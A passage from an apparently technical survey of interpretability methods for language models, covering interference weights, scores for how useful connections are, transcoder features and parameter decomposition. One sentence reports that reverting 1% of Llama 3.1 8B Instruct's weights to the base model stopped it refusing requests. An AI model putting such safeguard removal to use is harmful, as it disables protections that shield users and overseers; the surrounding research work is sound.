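The researchers had more success finding a wider use for a connection they already knew about. In a new task, GPT-2 small read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. Adjusting three channels from the inhibition heads raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers chose the adjustment according to the position of the correct answer, so the model didn't solve the task unaided. Still, the result suggests that these channels help the model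 select items from a list in general, not just names.

Wang's other four communities would allow a stricter test of discovery. Researchers could use the weights to predict what one community does, then check whether ablating it impairs that behaviour more than others. Wang has not ablated any of the four, and their functions remain unknown.

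## Why a strong connection may do nothing useful

Some strong connections on a structural map may have no function. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the number of units using it, so a network can't set each virtual weight separately. Training a useful connection between two units also changes the weights between other units, sometimes by a large amount. The weights produced by this side effect are the interference weights mentioned earlier, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

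### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions, and three earlier features write to it. They respond to French text, Python code and chess commentary. Each should excite one later feature, which predicts French words, Python keywords or chess moves, and leave the other two alone. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three features have to overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If each later feature reads along its partner's direction, the virtual weights are:

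| Earlier feature | French words | Python keywords | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Python code | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chess commentary | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The intended connection from French text to French words comes with two unintended ones, and no other choice of directions avoids this. Suppose $n$ features each need a connection of strength 1 to one partner, through $d$ dimensions. The full table of virtual weights then has rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries add up to $n$. The squares of all its entries must therefore add up to at least $n^2/d$. Subtracting the $n$ intended connections and dividing by the number of unintended ones gives

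$$\text{average squared unintended weight} \;\ge\; \frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 0.25, which the example in the table above reaches. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, a typical unintended weight is at least 0.06. That is small compared with 1, but each feature has 4,095 such weights.

Unintended weights often do no damage. When only the French feature is active, at strength 1, the later features receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If they output zero for negative inputs, only the correct one becomes active. On a Python tutorial written in French, the French and Python features are both active and the inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two correct features respond at half strength. Interference therefore does damage only when features are active together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which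 almost never appear in the same text. An unintended connection between two such features rarely does damage, so training is unlikely to weaken it, even if it is large.

Intended connections can also interfere with one another. Chris Olah worked out how in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). If one connection runs from a source direction $u_1$ to a target direction $v_1$, and another from $u_2$ to $v_2$, their interference depends on

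$$(u_1 \cdot u_2)\,(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

If the sources of two connections overlap by 0.3 and their targets overlap by 0.2, each connection adds 6% of its strength to the other. If the sources or the targets are perpendicular, the connections don't interfere. Olah notes that interference can sometimes help, because two wanted connections can strengthen each other.

### Toy models with a known answer

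In a real language model, nobody knows which connections training was supposed to produce. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore trained small networks on tasks where they did know. In the simplest, the network has to reproduce 100 features after squeezing them through 20 dimensions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each feature is active 2% of the time. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ holds the 10,000 virtual weights, but the task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

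The researchers offer two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, so a weight of 0.7 with an ideal of 1 has an interference of −0.3. The second is the change in the loss when the weight is removed. Under the second definition, the same connection is useful, even though it is weaker than it should be. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained language model, where the ideal values are unknown.

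When researchers retrained the toy network from a different random start, the 100 intended weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining could therefore help identify interference, but only if researchers can match the units of the two networks, which is harder for neurons.

In a harder task, 128 features were put into 16 dimensions, with intended connections of many different strengths. The weaker intended connections overlapped in size with the interference, so discarding small weights isn't enough to separate the two. Researchers had seen a similar overlap in a real one-layer language model, in a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

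Another toy network had two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. A map of this network would prominently show connections that the network never used on its training data.

Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. They also note that interference weights are real connections. An unusual input that activates both features will send a signal through the weight between them, and some researchers suspect that this is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Whether interference is safe to ignore therefore depends on which inputs matter.

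### Measuring what a connection does

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and about 2.9 million parameters. It learned from English text and computer code. The researchers replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, then wrote out the virtual weight for every pair of units that can interact. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which gives these totals:

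| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to predictions, directly | 21 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21 million |
| Features to predictions | 17 million |
| Inputs to predictions, through what a head copies | 84 million |
| Inputs to features, through what a head copies | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine where a head attends | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters. The expanded version still produces the same predictions if one adds back the transcoder's small error.

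The researchers gave weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that raises the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source unit, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and the average runs over a large body of text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $w = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, the weight scores 0.02 at a position where token $j$ has a probability of 50%, but only 0.00008 where the probability is 0.1%. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

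Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when one removes the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping, and if the loss falls, it was doing harm. For the same kind of weight, the formula is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Suppose $sw = 2$ and $p_j$ is 1%. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 1.99 if token $j$ is correct, and lowers it by about 0.009 if it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful overall if token $j$ is correct more than once in about 230 times. Because one weight can help on some tokens and hurt on many others, finding the sign of its average effect takes a great deal of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight, but measured helpfulness only for selected examples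 and random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

### What the largest weights do

Some academic paper titles in the training data contain the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any prediction promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on a prediction is harmful. The weight has little effect in practice because other paths lower the score of "utions". The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times more effective. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings.

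Both ends of the connection in this example are tokens, "IN" and "utions", so the example doesn't depend on any doubtful choice of features. That leaves little room for the usual explanation of a puzzling weight, which is that someone has misunderstood one of the units.

Large weights are sometimes useful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones near the top.

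A third feature is active on newlines inside lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but position has little net effect on the feature because its contribution through the attention heads almost cancels the direct one. The most effective direct weights include large negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention carries a signal from the surrounding code to both newlines and whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to whitespace. A strong connection can therefore be useless because another route cancels it, and the connections that explain a feature's behaviour may be ones that keep it inactive.

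To check whether these examples were typical, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many of the most effective. Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes of virtual weight. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times as high as any harmful one. In this model, a very high effectiveness score is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but a very large virtual weight is not.

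### How much of the map can go

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a much smaller map that still predicts text well. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and tested the result on new text. The full model's loss on that text is 3.38 nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats makes the correct token about 1% less likely on average.

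| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing weights by size did much more damage at every level. Still, the 50 million remaining weights outnumber the original parameters 17 to one. Cutting the map to 1% of its weights, about the size of the original model, seriously harmed its predictions.

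A better score might allow more weights to be removed, so the researchers measured helpfulness directly in another random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of them helped, about 13% had no effect, and the rest did harm. Many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. That would leave tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. The researchers suspect that no other way of ranking these weights would work much better than ranking them by effectiveness.

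Helpfulness is very unevenly distributed across the weights. The most helpful 2.43% account for an estimated 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for an estimated 99%. The 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, fewer than three times the number of parameters. This result would be much more encouraging if each of those weights were easy to interpret.

That estimate is uncertain because it rests on about 190 weights, or 2.43% of the sample, and a few extremely helpful weights that the sample missed could change it considerably. The remaining 10% of the helpfulness may also matter. Scaling the sample up to the whole model gives a total positive helpfulness of about 6.1 nats. A tenth of that is about 0.6 nats, and losing it would make the correct token 46% less likely on average. By the same rough calculation, removing all the harmful weights would recover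 about 0.5 nats.

These figures assume that the effects of removing many weights add up, which they don't. The total help minus the total harm comes to about 5.7 nats, but the model is only 4.9 nats better than guessing every token with equal probability. If two connections supply the same information, removing either one may have almost no effect, while removing both does real damage. Nobody has tested the 2.43% set by deleting everything else, because that would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights.

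Searching directly for a good set of connections would avoid the need to add up separate effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, do this for other components. At each training step, their method picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components intact, replaces the others with their values from another input, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. They also applied the method to ordinary weights, and found that returning 1% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values in the base model was enough to stop the model refusing requests. A similar search over virtual weights would test more directly how small a working map can be.

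### Weighting connections by use

Effectiveness and helpfulness are expensive to measure in large models. Two cheaper scores multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two units are active together. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from an earlier unit $i$ to a later unit $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average input that unit $j$ receives from unit $i$, counting only positions where $j$ is active:

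$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[a_i\, \mathbf{1}_{a_j > 0}\bigr]$$

The target-weighted form, TWERA, gives more weight to positions where unit $j$ is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Suppose unit $j$ has an activation of 2 on 4% of tokens, and unit $i$ has an activation of 3 on half of those. If $V_{ij} = 0.05$, ERA is $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 3 = 0.003$. TWERA is $0.05 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.075$, which is the average contribution of unit $i$ when $j$ is active. A second unit might have a virtual weight of 0.8 to unit $j$, but if it were never active when $j$ is, both of its scores would be zero.

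ERA gives higher scores to targets that are often active, because it averages over all the text. TWERA divides by the target's average activation, so it compares common and rare targets more fairly. The product $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ can also dominate the result, so a tiny virtual weight between two units that are nearly always active together can outrank a much larger one. These scores therefore reorder the whole map rather than only removing useless connections.

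Both scores need recorded activations from a large and varied body of text, plus an average for each pair of units. Rare combinations are the main problem. If two units are active together on one token in 100 million, a sample of 100 million tokens has about a 37% chance of missing the combination, which would make their connection look unused. Changing the text can also change the scores, just as it changes an activity map. Anthropic's researchers earlier found that many virtual weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, which suggests interference but doesn't rule out rare uses.

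Like correlations, these scores miss successful inhibition. Suppose the other inputs to unit $j$ add up to 2, and unit $i$ contributes −3. Unit $j$ then receives −1 and stays inactive, so the position adds nothing to either score. But without the connection, unit $j$ would output 2. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated effectiveness for weights into features by recalculating the feature's output without the weight, instead of counting only positions where the feature was active. They found that ERA, with similar adjustments, gave results close to effectiveness, and they doubt that a more refined score would make much difference.

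*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar correction for a related problem, the interference between features when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. It measures effective interference by multiplying the overlap between two features' directions by how often the features are active together and by how strongly. Two features with overlapping directions therefore have zero effective interference if they are never active together.

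A small experiment suggests that weighting connections by use, as TWERA does, can help explain what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to represent green. In the TWERA weights, one mainly fed features for numerical colour codes, while the other fed features for naming colours. Inhibiting the colour-naming feature changed a model's answer for the colour of grass from green to red. Inhibiting the colour-code feature left that answer unchanged, but it changed the model's answer when asked for the hexadecimal code for green.

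They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which inhibiting only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, the right feature's average position was 0.457 when Opus saw only the text that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the top connections by TWERA. The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small test. The comparison shows that downstream connections are informative, but not that weighting them by use makes them so, because no condition ranked connections by raw virtual weight.

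### What carries over to maps of neurons

The shortage of dimensions affects neurons at least as much as transcoder features. The tiny model has 16 features per residual stream dimension. By layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 27,648 earlier neurons have written to a stream with 768 dimensions, which is 36 neurons per dimension. A neuron has one write vector for all its outgoing connections, so changing that vector to improve one connection will usually change many others.

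The strong neuron pairs that Wang found are far above chance, but that doesn't make them useful. Training might push two vectors together because that improves other connections, and if the two neurons are never active together, nothing in the training data would push the vectors apart. The activity of wired pairs is correlated, so this is less likely as a general explanation, but some individual wires could still be interference. Even a wire between correlated neurons could have little effect on the output, as many connections do.

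The figures from the tiny model don't apply directly to neurons. The model has only one MLP layer, so it has no connections from one neuron or transcoder feature to another, and Turner and colleagues never measured the kind of weight that makes up most of a neuron map. Their features are also more specific than most neurons. If two neurons each have several roles, the weight between them might be essential for one pair of roles and harmful for another, and an average would hide this. Many neurons, including those in GPT-2, also output small negative values instead of zero, so anyone using ERA would have to decide when a neuron counts as active.

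The tiny model also has no normalisation, so its virtual weights have the same strength in every context, unlike those in GPT-2. In a deeper model, the effect of a connection between two neurons also depends on what all the later layers do with the second neuron's output. We can still measure helpfulness by removing the connection and running the rest of the model, but the shortcuts that made effectiveness quick to calculate no longer give exact answers.

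Measuring all 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small this way would be impractical, but the 2,066 wires are few enough to test one at a time. Testing each on ten million tokens would take about 20 billion tokens in total, which is manageable for such a small model. If removing the wires raised the loss no more than removing weaker connections between similarly active neurons in the same layers, a high coupling score would be a poor guide to which connections the model needs.

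## Maps between learned features and parameter components

When two neurons each have several roles, the virtual weight between them is hard to interpret because one number stands for many possible relations. Some researchers therefore still aim to map the whole network, but use other units instead of neurons. These can be features, learned from the model's activations, or parameter components, which are pieces of the weight matrices. Ideally, each unit would have a single role. But finding these units requires training, and a poor set makes the map misleading.

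### Virtual weights between features

A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder vector $e$ and writes to it through its decoder vector $d$. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at some token position, its direct contribution to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer is

$$\underbrace{a_i}_{\text{depends on the text}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, credit this split to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, whose 2024 paper was one of the first two on transcoders. The formula is the same as for two neurons, but few features are active at once, so most of the contributions on any token are exactly zero. In the transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, each of the last eight layers has about 16,000 features, of which 13 to 41 are active on average, depending on the layer. The fixed map still covers about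 87 billion pairs of features in different layers across the whole model.

Like the virtual weight between neurons, $d_i \cdot e_j$ covers only the direct path. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic later proposed placing a matrix between the two vectors to describe how the intervening layers transmit the signal, with attention patterns and other nonlinearities held at their values for the current text. This makes the attributions more reliable, but the matrix changes with the text, so a pair of features no longer has a fixed weight.

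### Describing features without a corpus

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens to find out how much the fixed weights reveal about each feature. The method works through the layers in order. It compares each feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this feature and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. It can also add the tokens that the decoder vector promotes.

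The final check matters because the rule for choosing earlier features accepts many by chance. A feature passes if its virtual weight is more than three standard deviations above the average. Even if the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer would pass. Checking the tokens removes many of the resulting mistakes from the description, but it doesn't show that any particular connection matters.

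The researchers tested WeightLens on transcoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using about 250 features per layer. They compared its feature descriptions with ones that a language model wrote from the text that activated each feature most. A language model then judged all the descriptions. WeightLens generally did better on clarity, which measures whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature. It also generally did better on responsiveness, which measures whether the feature responds more to such text than to random text.

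The text-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on text that fits its description. WeightLens can therefore find real triggers while missing others. Changing a single feature rarely moved the model's output in the direction any method's description implied.

WeightLens also can't describe every feature: it found tokens that passed the final check for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Many of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. For example, one feature in Gemma's layer 12 is active on things that the text has already mentioned or that it marks with words like "the", "this" or "former". This feature depends on information that attention heads bring from other positions, so a list of tokens would miss what it detects. Text-based descriptions also did poorly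 on features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so the problem isn't limited to reading weights.

For context-dependent features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a second method that runs text through the model and groups a feature's activations by which earlier features and attention heads caused them. In layer 7, they found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, which they interpret as a sign that many features there have several roles. Some groups may be variants of one role, but a transcoder feature isn't guaranteed to have only one.

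### Grouping features into parcels

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* reduces the number of units by clustering sparse autoencoder features that respond similarly across a large collection of tasks. The researchers tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose 270 because it gave the best combined score for clustering quality and useful, distinct descriptions. They call the groups parcels, after the regions in maps of the brain.

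The structural map links parcels according to the alignment of feature directions in different layers. It has at most 72,630 directed links, few enough to search. A parcel can include features from several layers, so two parcels can have links in both directions, which two neurons can't. Parcel 14, which responds to contradictions between statements, has features in seven layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the map links it to three other parcels.

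The researchers use this map to study failures such as hallucination. They measure which parcels' activations vary together while the model produces good and bad answers, then use the structural links to interpret the differences. They also report that parcels involved in simpler capabilities tend to be more connected in the structural map.

The parcels seem to be meaningful groups. Texts that activate the same parcel are more similar than texts that activate different ones (0.64 against 0.43), and intervening on parcels tends to change the output in the way expected from their descriptions. But these tests don't evaluate the links between parcels. The links also need careful interpretation if the autoencoders represent the residual stream itself, because two aligned features in different layers may be the same signal carried along unchanged, with no computation between them.

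The map's parcels depend on the choice of tasks, even though the map doesn't begin with a single behaviour. For example, adding many programming tasks could split one parcel into several and change the links without changing the model's weights.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder may compute an MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, and it leaves the attention heads as they are. Parameter decomposition avoids both problems by writing each of the model's own weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model should need only a few of them on any given input.

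Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so storing a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as storing the network. Attributions estimated which components mattered on each input. Later that year, some of the same researchers introduced a stochastic version that used much smaller components and tested them by partly removing random combinations. Both versions were applied mainly to toy models.

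In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a complete language model. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The method splits each weight matrix as follows:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^{\top}$, called a subcomponent, reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

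Neurons already give one decomposition of this form, because an MLP's input matrix is a sum of pieces that each read along one neuron's read vector and write only to that neuron. In parameter decomposition, one subcomponent can write to many neurons, and several can write to the same neuron. There can also be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions, unlike in the singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues used to split attention heads.

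A separate network predicts how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token. Its prediction $g$, called causal importance, is 0 for a subcomponent that one can remove without affecting the output and 1 for one that has to stay. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g = 1$, the subcomponent always keeps its full strength. If $g = 0$, its strength can be anything from zero to full, and the model's output should stay the same. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together to keep the output close to the original while making the total causal importance as small as possible.

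This test is demanding because it allows every combination of strengths. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary under a simpler test. But removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both must be counted as necessary here. The requirement also rules out a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example, because leaving several of those pieces on at once would make the output wrong.

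The stochastic version chose $r$ at random, which in a language model missed some harmful combinations that made outputs worse than random guessing. The new version therefore also searches for the values of $r$ that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to limit that change. It adds a penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often. Without this penalty, one subcomponent could combine two unrelated functions, since the model would need only one subcomponent at a time whether the functions were combined or separate.

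### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were in use after training. That is fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, even though the subcomponents also cover attention. On average, the model needs 205 of the 9,972 at each token position, or 2.1%.

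The table shows how well the model predicts new text with the remainder $\Delta$ removed. The last column gives the point in the original training at which the model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
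| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model runs with only the needed subcomponents, its loss rises by 0.23, which makes the correct token about 20% less likely on average. This is a modest increase for so few subcomponents, but the original model had already reached this higher loss after 12% of its training. Keeping more of its later improvements would presumably require more subcomponents per token.

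In some combinations, the supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search for harmful strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. For comparison, it was 67 when every weight in the model was zero. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a weakness of the decomposition but don't think it should withstand every possible combination.

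Interference between circuits makes it difficult to say how robust a decomposition should be to removing circuits that have no role on the current input. Suppose 1,000 such circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some logit, at random. Their total is typically only about 0.3 in size, but removing just those with negative effects would leave a total of about 5. A sufficiently thorough search over which circuits to remove could therefore break even a perfect decomposition.

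With standard training methods, parameter decomposition achieved a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units. The comparison was biased in its favour, because it trains on the model's final output while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. With matching objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, though it held up better when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained for. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as features from standard transcoders, judging by how easily a language model could spot an unrelated text among texts that activated the same unit.

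The number of subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, even when the number provided increased eightfold. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. Enlarging a transcoder therefore changes which units there are to map, and eight times as many features per layer means 64 times as many pairs.

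### Connections between subcomponents

The clearest map in the work comes from attention. Where a head attends depends on the product of its query and key matrices. Splitting both matrices turns that product into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_{c,\,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\bigl(U_{Q,c} \cdot U_{K,c'}\bigr)\,V_{K,c'}^{\top}$$

The middle number is the fixed connection between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, though in this model it also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Whether a connection normally raises or lowers attention also depends on the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, which the researchers take from text.

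The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which leaves only 720 query-key pairs to examine in each of its six heads. One pair stands out at short distances in several heads, and the model needs both of its subcomponents on over 96% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect. A map that treats heads as units would show several heads doing similar things, but not that they share this mechanism.

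Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". On the structural map, its strongest connections are to two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it". On real text, the query subcomponent mostly matters when one of these words comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem", so the mapped connections help explain when the model uses it. Together they form a crude detector, though, which often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

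A fixed map across the MLPs is harder to make. An ordinary virtual weight connects a subcomponent that writes to the residual stream with a later one that reads from it. But inside an MLP, several subcomponents feed the same neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on their combined signal, so the effect of one subcomponent depends on which others are active. Bushnaq and colleagues report preliminary signs that these interactions are simpler than they might have been, but they can't yet fully explain them.

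For connections across the whole network, they instead calculate an attribution for each prompt:

$$\text{attribution}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)_{\text{direct}} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is a subcomponent's activation, $g$ is its causal importance, and the derivative leaves out routes through other subcomponents. The method requires an input text, and usually a particular prediction to explain, so it is much closer to circuit analysis than to a structural map.

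After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this word found six, which raised its probability to 90%. They showed two pathways, one carrying information about gender from "princess" and the other using the verb to predict a pronoun. But when the remaining subcomponents were set to strengths that harmed the prediction, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A search for a set that could withstand such strengths kept 150 subcomponents. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out much of what stops the model from predicting something else.

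### Decomposing only what some inputs need

Even for this small model, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model itself. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) presents a version of the method that uses less compute and decomposes only the weights the model needs for chosen inputs.

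Their method trains on two streams of text. On the chosen inputs, a small set of subcomponents has to reproduce the model's output without the remainder $\Delta$. On other text, $\Delta$ stays fully on and handles whatever the chosen inputs don't require. Without this second stream, the subcomponents could contain arbitrary connections that never matter on the chosen inputs but do damage elsewhere when a researcher removes them.

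In one experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model using text in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. With only these, the model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's (a KL divergence of about 0.6), but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English, the reduced model tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

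They also checked whether the method finds the same subcomponents when run again, using two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two decompositions from different random seeds agreed strongly, especially on the directions that subcomponents read from. They then decomposed each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

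In a larger, twelve-layer model, researchers swapped the write directions of subcomponents that seemed specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had never optimised for such a swap, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents read and write as described. However, these completions are unusually simple, and the researchers chose them because they appear so often in code.

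Vigouroux and Sharkey call their method unsupervised because the researcher supplies texts but doesn't define a correct answer, a measure of success or a contrasting prompt, as activation patching would require. But choosing the texts limits what the method can find, much as choosing a behaviour would. A mechanism that the model never uses on those texts stays inside $\Delta$, and a backup for one that it does use may stay there too. The subcomponents also describe only how the model handles the chosen texts, so they may not match those from a full decomposition. The result is a map of the weights the model uses for one kind of input, and combining many such maps wouldn't necessarily give a consistent map of the whole network.

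### Learned units or neurons

If a decomposition finds units that belong to the network, repeating it should find them again. Full decompositions did much worse on this test than the two-prompt version. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best matches between two seeds had average cosine similarities of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Random directions would give best matches of only about 0.1, so the two decompositions share real structure. But a map of connections depends on the exact directions, and replacing a unit with one at a cosine of 0.5 could change most of its virtual weights. The stable number of subcomponents therefore doesn't mean the method has found a single correct set.

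The learned units can also have more than one role. In the "princess" example, one of the main subcomponents on the gender pathway is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. Transcoders and parameter decomposition also depend on the text used to train them. If that text contains little Finnish, for example, the units may poorly describe how the model processes Finnish, even if the model performs well in Finnish.

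Neurons avoid these difficulties. They are where the network applies its nonlinearity, and they are the same for everyone who studies the same model. Mapping them takes seconds and introduces no reconstruction error. Switching to features may not be necessary to get small circuits, since neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits in Arora and colleagues' test. Neurons are therefore the safer starting point for finding which parts of a network are strongly connected. Features and subcomponents are often better for explaining what passes between those parts, as long as researchers check the resulting predictions by intervening in the original model.

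It may be possible to combine these advantages by keeping neurons as the units but splitting the connections between them. Avrahamy and colleagues' ROTATE divides a neuron's vectors into channels that together approximately reproduce the original. If one neuron's write vector is roughly $\sum_i w_i$ and a later neuron's read vector is roughly $\sum_j r_j$, their virtual weight is

$$r \cdot w \approx \sum_{i,\,j} r_j \cdot w_i$$

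Each term would show how much of the connection comes from one channel of each neuron. Together, the terms could reveal whether a strong connection comes mostly from a single pair of channels or from many small overlaps that add up. This breakdown would probably be most useful in the middle and later layers, where ROTATE works best.

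## Networks trained to have few connections

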